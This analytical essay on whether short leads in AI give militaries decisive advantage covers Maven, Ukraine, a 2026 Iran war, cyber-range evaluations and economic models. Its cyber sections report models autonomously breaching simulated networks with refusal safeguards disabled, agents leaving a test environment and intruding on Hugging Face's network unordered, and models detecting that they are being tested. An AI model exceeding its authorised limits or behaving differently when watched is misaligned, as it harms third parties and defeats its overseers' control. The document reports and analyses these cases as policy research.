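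It is much harder to tell what AI the Chinese armed forces actually use. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China was the most capable competitor in AI and aimed to lead the world by 2030, but they were assessing its ability and intentions rather than military use. Procurement notices are somewhat more concrete. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from the Chinese armed forces that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but the unit may never receive a working system.

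China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade proves that the aircraft exist, and an exercise can show that a unit is able to operate them, but the country that owns the aircraft controls the conditions of both. The Cipher Brief also says that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and writing swarms into its doctrine, but it gives no numbers or dates.

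The clearest report of actual use is modest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, found that the Chinese armed forces were using DeepSeek in their effort to modernise their medical services.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so no enemy has tested its military AI. Maven failed its first users in Somalia and took several more years to become useful in war. Chinese systems may have similar faults that tenders and parades would not reveal, or China may have avoided some of them by studying Maven.

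### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine each side has had to react to the other's changes within weeks or months. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, Russian jamming had cut that to 6 percent. He added that a new weapon in Ukraine was most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

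Even the 18th Airborne Corps was slow by that standard, because its 90-day development cycle is about twice as long as the Russians needed to make Excalibur nearly useless.

Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides tried to get around this with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Russia was using them by 2024, and Ukraine had its own in large numbers within about a year. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if they lose contact. Ukraine's long-range drones, which fly up to 600 miles, can navigate without satellite signals by comparing their camera images with stored satellite images.

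Scharre reports that drones now cause most Russian casualties and that Ukraine builds four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Iran supplied thousands of drones to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. In that case Russia, a great power, was the follower and had little trouble copying a much poorer country's weapon.

These cycles are short because the changes are small, such as a new frequency, a piece of code or a spool of cable. Units can also test a change against the enemy the same week. Figures on drone losses and casualties come largely from the two armies and their supporters, who have reasons to exaggerate. Still, drones have made it hard for either army to mass forces in the open, and neither has kept a lead in drones long enough to impose terms on the other.

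### The war with Iran

The war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was probably the first in which an armed force used language models on a large scale. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before. Officials told Terrill that the total passed 2,000 within 96 hours, and Stanley put it at 13,000 in 38 days.

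If these claims are right, the Americans hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and roughly 330 a day after that, far fewer than the 5,000 a day that Maven can reportedly process. After the first day, the number of aircraft and weapons, or of targets worth hitting, must have limited the bombing more than the speed of analysis did. The totals are uncertain because Stanley refers to 13,000 targets and Scharre to over 13,000 strikes, and several strikes can hit the same target.

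AI also helped with transport. An official at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said specialists on its operations floor built 33 applications in the first two weeks. One summarised the previous day's movements in 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. About half of the 33 were still in use in the autumn. These figures come from a single interview and nobody has confirmed them independently, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*.

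Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region before the fighting stopped on 8 April. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. In June, Iran's government still held power and controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Scharre concludes that the United States did not achieve its objectives.

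Scharre sees the war as a sign that the American technological advantage is shrinking. Cheap drones let weaker states hit distant bases and force the defender to spend far more than the attacker. A Patriot missile costs $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone $35,000 or less. By his count, the United States used about half of its Patriots in the war. He expects that within months China's armed forces will have AI models as good as those the Americans used in Iran. The advantage would then depend on which military adopts them first. He wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips, limit distillation and use the time gained to reorganise.

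Scharre's argument about drones is stronger than his argument about AI. Iran used drones to do damage it could not have done with aircraft, and the United States will need years to replace its interceptors. But a Chinese model that matches Claude would give China only one component of a system like Maven, which took the United States nine years to spread to 100,000 people.

The outcome in Iran is also weak evidence that AI narrowed the gap. The United States struck targets across Iran for more than five weeks and lost few people. It failed to turn the campaign into a settlement, as it had failed to do in Iraq and Afghanistan before it had language models.

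### Whether a lead of months matters

The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Maven's history shows that this is roughly true of a whole platform. But if both sides are equally slow to absorb AI, the leader stays ahead for just as long. The claim therefore holds only if the follower puts its models to military use faster or catches up in AI models in the meantime.

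Both are quite possible over nine years. If the leader is seven months ahead and takes as long as Maven did to reach 100,000 users, a follower that needs 6 percent less time would draw level. The follower could also build its platform with today's weaker models and install better ones when it gets them. The gap in models when both platforms are ready would then matter, and today's gap is a poor guide to it.

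A lead of months is much harder to erase once both sides have working platforms and are upgrading the models in them than when they are still building those platforms. The Americans took under 16 months to get from the deal for Claude to its use in the Iran war. A follower seven months behind would have to do the same job in nearly half the time to draw level.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, says in OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on armed forces is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compares the military to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. This is an experienced official's judgement, not a measurement. Maven's first year supports him, since the troops in Somalia had the software and could not use it. But the software was also bad, and Maven became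 useful partly because the algorithms improved.

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) take the opposite view in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*. They predict that the first force to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will gain an advantage "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and they acknowledge a commercial interest. The United States was a first mover with language models in Iran and still could not impose its terms. That is only a partial test, because their prediction is about agents that plan, supply and direct a whole campaign, and Maven did far less.

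How often a force updates its AI models may matter as much as who has the best one. A force that installs the newest model available to it every 90 days will be using models that are about a month and a half old on average, while a force that does so once a year will be using models that are about six months old. That gap of four and a half months is about as large as the lower estimates of the American lead over China, so a leader that updated once a year could lose most or all of its lead to a follower that updated every 90 days.

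## What tests of AI in cyber operations show

Armed forces can probably put a new AI model to use faster in cyber operations than in any other kind of fighting. A model that breaks into computers is software, so a state needs no factory and can run as many copies as its chips allow. Its users already work at computers in intelligence agencies and cyber commands, so they do not have to wait for new vehicles or reorganised divisions. If both sides need only weeks to adopt such a model, differences in conversion time can lengthen or shorten the window of advantage only by weeks, and the window lasts about as long as the lead in models.

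### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it.

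Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

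Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

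### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also rates models by task length, as METR does, but it uses short, self-contained cyber tasks and an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts its February 2026 estimate at 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a developer six months ahead of a rival has a model that can handle tasks 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.7 times at the slower rate.

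Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The 4.7-month figure has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. But leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on general software tasks imply 4.2 months. So the evidence for doubling within months is fairly good, at least for tasks like these.

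### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a tougher simulation, "Zero Energy", with help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. It represents a company doing sensitive research and, unlike the earlier simulations, has strong security controls and no route that the designers left open on purpose. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

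On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two AI models had succeeded on its hardened cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost less than a twentieth as much as one Patriot missile, not counting the staff and intelligence a real operation needs.

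The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even a short lead could be valuable. A model a few months behind looks slightly worse on a gradual measure, but it may fail every time against a particular network that the leader's model always enters. All 23 successes were against the same network, however, so they are weak evidence of what share of other networks the Astra models could enter.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, but a government might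 well get a version without them.

Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

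*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, offers a partial check because the firm used real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This suggests a large improvement, but not a change from solving none of the challenges to solving all of them. The evaluation is not fully independent because Irregular worked on it with OpenAI.

### Restricted releases and the defender's head start

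A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, according to Fortune (2026). Once users install the repairs, an attacker with an equally good model can no longer use those flaws against them.

Developers have tried to give defenders time to do this. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a group of companies and rival laboratories for security testing, as part of an initiative that Epoch AI values at more than $100 million. OpenAI had its own programme for trusted organisations, including large banks and security firms, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI later judged that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold, meaning it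 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version usually refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5 percent of the time when testers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work.

The head start ends when somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, because no company can then refuse its users' requests or close their accounts. Haigh expects an open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, based on the lag that AISI has measured in open models.

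Defenders may not be able to use the time well. In Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, three security experts warn that AI is finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update. Many armed forces would struggle to do either, because their weapons contain decades-old software that engineers must test carefully before changing. National defences may take even longer. The AI-powered system that GCHQ is building to protect Britain may need five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

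A head start for defenders also helps the leader's rivals. A patch for widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including a hostile army. A government that wants to use a flaw for attack therefore has to keep it secret, which leaves its own networks exposed.

### The National Security Agency's trials

The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American military networks and spies on foreign ones. In August 2026 Hindustan Times, relaying the New York Times, reported that the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos model for both jobs, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The NSA was using the model experimentally to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament".

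In August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the NSA was still trying to find out whether the model could get into highly protected foreign networks. So even the world's best-funded signals intelligence agency needed months to learn what a new model could do for it. Nobody has published the results of the NSA's tests.

### From a test network to a real target

AISI's simulations give the model a target on a network it can reach. A military planner first has to find out which computers control, say, an enemy's air defences, whether they connect to any outside network, and what the enemy will do if they fail. This can take a lot of preparation. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and a way into a site with no internet connection. Most experts believe its makers were American and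 Israeli. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

Some states already have access to networks they might attack. Chinese hackers had entered American communications and infrastructure networks before models like Mythos existed. Jen Easterly, former head of the US civilian cyber defence agency, told the New York Times that AI could greatly increase the speed and scale of such attacks. A better model could considerably shorten the work that remains for a state with this access.

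A planner must also consider how long a flaw will stay useful. Using it may reveal it to the victim, who can then repair it. Unused flaws once lasted longer than many people assumed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that such an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and found that outsiders discovered only about 6 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. Both figures come from a time when people did the searching. If several countries now run similar models on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a stockpile built during a six-month lead could lose much of its value soon after the lead ends.

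This gives the leader a reason to attack early. Analysts at the research organisation RAND have considered a disabling first cyber strike, but such a strike would require many break-ins to work at the same moment, and defenders would start responding as soon as they noticed the first.

### Cyberattacks in past wars

Cyberattacks have so far had modest effects in war. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored power within six hours by operating switches by hand. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems,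 some of which the Ukrainian armed forces used, but Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

How far this record applies to AI depends on why the effects were small. If the attackers lacked skilled people, models that work for a few hundred dollars could change the result by letting a state attack thousands of targets instead of a handful. If victims can usually repair or work around the damage, more attacks would add less. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) favours the second kind of explanation. He argues that an attacker who wants more speed, stronger effects or better control usually has to give up some of the others. AI clearly helps with speed, but the tests provide almost no evidence about whether it strengthens effects or improves control.

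Attacks in late 2026 fit the view that AI has mainly made hacking faster and cheaper. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but said they exploited old weaknesses and let attackers do nothing they couldn't do with ordinary attacks. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Benefit and pension payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But these attackers may not have had the best models, and a state preparing for war would have reason to save its strongest attacks.

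### Agents that exceed their orders

A commander also needs an AI agent to attack only authorised targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cyber test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the incident as proof that AI can now carry out a whole intrusion in the real world. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cyber services, and its report urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence. The incident is also a reason for caution, because nobody had ordered the intrusion.

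OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits better than its predecessor. The company reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it acknowledges that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

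In war, an agent that strays could damage a neutral country's hospitals, reveal access that spies spent years gaining, or enter a nuclear command network that its government had decided to leave alone. Even without AI, NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and cost companies, including some in Russia, billions of dollars. Commanders can reduce the risk by having a person approve each important step, but the operation then moves only as fast as that person can check the agent's work.

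## Arguments and models of a much faster conversion with advanced AI

Some writers expect advanced AI to cut the time between a new technology and decisive advantage to a few years, or even months. Steam and electricity took decades because people had to invent the uses, build the machines and retrain the troops. Sufficiently advanced AI might do much of that work itself.

The argument has three steps:

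1. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability.
2. Superhuman AI researchers develop weapons in a few years that would otherwise have taken decades.
3. Automated factories build those weapons in large numbers.

If all three steps work, the leader fields forces its rival cannot match before the rival's AI catches up. Direct evidence exists only for the first step, because nobody has yet built the AI researchers and factories the other two require.

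### How short a lead could be enough

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain increases the effort available for the next one. If the transition takes days or weeks, a project that starts a few months ahead finishes before its nearest competitor begins, but if it takes decades, several projects can go through it at the same time.

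Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a sudden jump is unnecessary. Even if progress speeds up gradually, a lead of a given length is worth more when everything is moving faster:

**progress contained in the lead = length of the lead × speed-up**

If technology advances ten times as fast as normal, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the normal pace.

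Leopold Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to war in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks American military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's in 1991, and he compares a future lead in superintelligence to that gap. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, which roughly matches his claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A six-month lead would be as large only if progress were 40 to 60 times as fast as normal.

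The comparison with Iraq probably overstates what technology can do alone, since Biddle's simulations showed that the result depended heavily on Iraqi mistakes. The coalition's weapons were also already in service with trained crews, while a lead in AI begins as software.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but for a different reason. In a rapid transition, a few months might separate AI at about human level from AI well above it. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough for a decisive advantage even before wide deployment, for example by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking or by threatening its leaders with small drone swarms. A state that could do this would not need to carry out the second and third steps on a large scale.

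Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND call such inventions "wonder weapons" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their main example is a first cyber strike so effective that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. They argue that governments should prepare for this possibility, but they do not forecast it. The cyber tests of 2026 make such a strike somewhat more plausible, but it would require many break-ins like those in the tests to succeed at once.

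### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies reported rapid automation of their own research in 2026. Anthropic's automation index indicated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the index. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

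These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise a lot without speeding up progress proportionally. If researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out when the process would feed itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any more human researchers, training chips or other outside inputs. In their model this happens if

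**return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1**

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that results from a one percent change in another.

- **Return to research.** Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both improved or grown about threefold a year. A threefold improvement in algorithms means that developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same ability.
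- **Effect of better algorithms on AI.** They estimate this at about 6.5. In practical terms, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **Effect of better AI on research.** They have almost no direct evidence for this term, so they work out how large it would have to be. With the other two values, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

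Each additional point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score has actually raised productivity by at most about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. The true gain is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and because coding is only part of research.

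The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is rising, so the condition could hold soon if it does not already.

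Progress could still speed up below the threshold. Companies would just have to keep adding people, data and chips to sustain it.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop as AI improves. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to ration its chips among their experiments. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, an AI can at most double the speed of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at, then stalls on the rest.

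### Whether faster research would lengthen the lead

A self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself make the lead longer in months. If the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, the leader's advantage in ability grows during the transition, but the lead remains six months. The lead lengthens only if better AI speeds up the leader's research more than copying speeds up the follower's.

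A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that advanced AI would make copying much harder. If AI did the research inside a data centre, few people would know the important secrets, so few could leak them or be recruited as spies. The commenter also thinks less advanced states would struggle to hack a more advanced one. The argument about secrecy is plausible for ideas, which now spread largely through people.

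The leader's position is less secure if someone steals the model itself. Situational Awareness warns that a thief who copied the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might even reach superintelligence first if it took fewer safety precautions. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model.

### From research to weapons in service

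A weapon needs testing, production and trained users as well as research. Suppose a new weapon normally takes 15 years from the start of research to widespread use, and research takes five of them. These figures and those below are illustrative.

| What speeds up | Research | Testing | Production | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 15 years |
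| Research, tenfold | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10.5 years |
| Research tenfold, testing and production twofold | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 years |
| Everything, tenfold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 years |

Making research ten times as fast saves 4.5 years, or 30 percent of the programme. Even instant research would leave ten years of other work. To cut the programme to 18 months, the state has to speed up every stage.

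The effect on the window of advantage depends on how soon the follower gets similar AI. Suppose both states begin this programme on the same day. The leader has AI that makes research ten times faster from the start, and the follower gets it six months later. The leader finishes its research in six months. By then the follower has done a tenth of its own, and with the AI it finishes the rest in 5.4 months. If the other stages take both states equally long, the follower fields the weapon 5.4 months after the leader. If the follower never gets the AI, it fields the weapon 4.5 years after the leader.

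If every stage becomes ten times as fast for each state once it has the AI, the leader's head start is again 5.4 months. The leader then fields a new weapon every 18 months, so the follower is less than a third of a generation behind. Every stage would have to be about 30 times as fast for a six-month lead to put the leader a full generation ahead.

AI may speed up testing by simulating it, but a simulation can only be as accurate as its data. Maven's algorithms did worse on unfamiliar terrain, and a simulation of an enemy's secret weapons would be missing more data.

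Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why fast AI research might not lead to equally fast weapons research. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. An AI can learn from millions of attempts at a faster algorithm because a computer can check each one within minutes, but testing whether a new missile survives five years at sea is slower and more expensive. The acceleration may therefore begin mainly in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can verify. This includes much cyber work, which is one more reason to expect a fast military effect there first.

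Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can move only as fast as people and organisations change, and they expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, most of the final ten years in the example would remain, however good the research AI became.

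This objection still applies in war, but less strongly, because a government that fears defeat will accept risks that a hospital would not. The Pentagon quickly put Claude to use in a war, but it had already spent years building Maven.

### Factories that build factories

The third step matters because a design has no military effect until somebody builds it. Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to solve robotics and automate physical work as well. He thinks economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year and robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

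*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, so the number of workers no longer limits output. Finally, factories might use nanotechnology to build things from very small parts. The second stage needs robots that can do nearly every job in their own supply chain, from mining to repair. If people still have to do even a few of those jobs, the speed at which they work limits how fast output can grow.

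An economy growing 30 percent a year would take ten years to become about ten times as large as a rival that started at the same size and grew 3 percent a year. The rival would also have to go without the technology for that whole decade.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers whether a leader could pull away even if others also grow quickly. Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. But Davidson argues that growth rates might rise for a time after AGI, so a country that started earlier would be growing faster at each moment than the countries behind it. According to Forethought, the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

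If two countries start with equal output and the follower repeats the leader's growth exactly one year later, the leader would produce 99 percent of their combined output only after growing 99-fold in a single year. This is because the leader's advantage equals its growth over the past year. After a year of 30 percent growth, for example, it would be 30 percent larger than the follower. A leader that grew less than 99-fold would have to stop the follower from repeating its growth, for example by withholding technology or taking resources that the follower needs. Davidson examines trade, the spread of technology and resources in space, all of which affect whether the leader could do this.

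Davidson calls the post speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively. Forethought also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission for military questions, because rivals would have a strong reason to act early against a country on course to produce nearly everything.

The country that leads in AI might also not be the one that benefits most from this step. Aschenbrenner points out that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If building power plants and factories becomes the main constraint, a state that is months behind in AI but builds much faster could field more weapons first.

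### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when a temporary lead in AGI fades and when it grows. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one that reinforces itself and leaves the follower unable to restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in income and productive capacity, and Sytsma leaves open whether a state could turn it into military or political dominance.

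The model has two economies and tracks the gaps between them.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI | Experience from using AI; in some runs, better AI building better AI | The follower copies |
| Use of AI in the economy | Better AI is worth using for more jobs | The follower adopts it too; the leader runs short of chips |
| Chips, data centres and power | The richer economy can invest more | The follower builds its own |
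| Other capital | Higher income pays for more investment | The leader's extra capital wears out |

If chips are plentiful, the outcome depends on the first two gaps. In simplified notation, once the head start is over:

**change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap**

**change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap**

a and d are the rates at which the quality gap and the use gap change on their own. If a is −0.2, copying closes the quality gap at about 20 percent a year. b measures how much using AI improves its quality, and c measures how much higher quality increases its use. When a and d are both negative, the lead fades if a × d is greater than b × c and grows if it is smaller.

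For example, suppose a and d are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears over time. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower is copying just as fast as before. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it does not require AI that improves itself.

A shortage of chips usually slows the flywheel by limiting how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader can also spend its higher income on more chips, use more AI, learn from using it and earn still more. If this reinvestment outpaces the follower's copying and building, the shortage prevents the poorer follower from catching up.

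The last route is an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a is positive. The quality gap then grows faster as it widens, because better AI builds better AI more quickly than the follower can copy it. This always produces divergence in the ranges Sytsma uses.

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months. The share of runs that converged was about a fifth regardless of the head start's length. In about half of the runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The remaining runs counted as divergent, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average, too small a lead to be decisive.

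Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5 percent) had an intelligence explosion from the outset. The table uses that estimate to compare runs with and without one. "Strong denial" means that the follower severely restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and AI progress once the leader is five times as rich.

| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
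|---|---|---|
| Runs, approximate | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share, approximate | 78% | 5% |
| 100-fold gaps that strong denial prevented | 11.5% | 92.8% |

The high share of runs that ended in dominance is therefore mostly a result of the range chosen for a. The model provides no evidence that this range or its other assumptions are true, so the share is not the probability that AI will produce dominance.

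The top of that range also depends on a judgement. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then made the simplifying assumption that a quarter of the gain would remain as a gap after the follower had copied what it could. If only a twentieth remained, the top of the range would be about 0.1 instead of 0.5, and far fewer runs would contain an explosion that strong.

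Cunningham and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on this assumption. They found that AI research was probably not yet accelerating by itself, which makes a strongly positive value of *a* less likely today. But they studied AI progress as a whole, while *a* depends on how much of the leader's progress the follower can copy.

Even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. A smaller gap could be enough for military advantage, but the model gives little support to the idea that an economic lead becomes decisive within months. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers in every job, that it stays under its owners' control, and that no war or new alliance interrupts the process. Relaxing the first assumption slows the divergence in some cases but does not prevent it.

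### Opponents who adapt

The final objection is that better AI might not produce quick victories even if all three steps worked. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that war limits the value of intelligence and speed because the enemy reacts.

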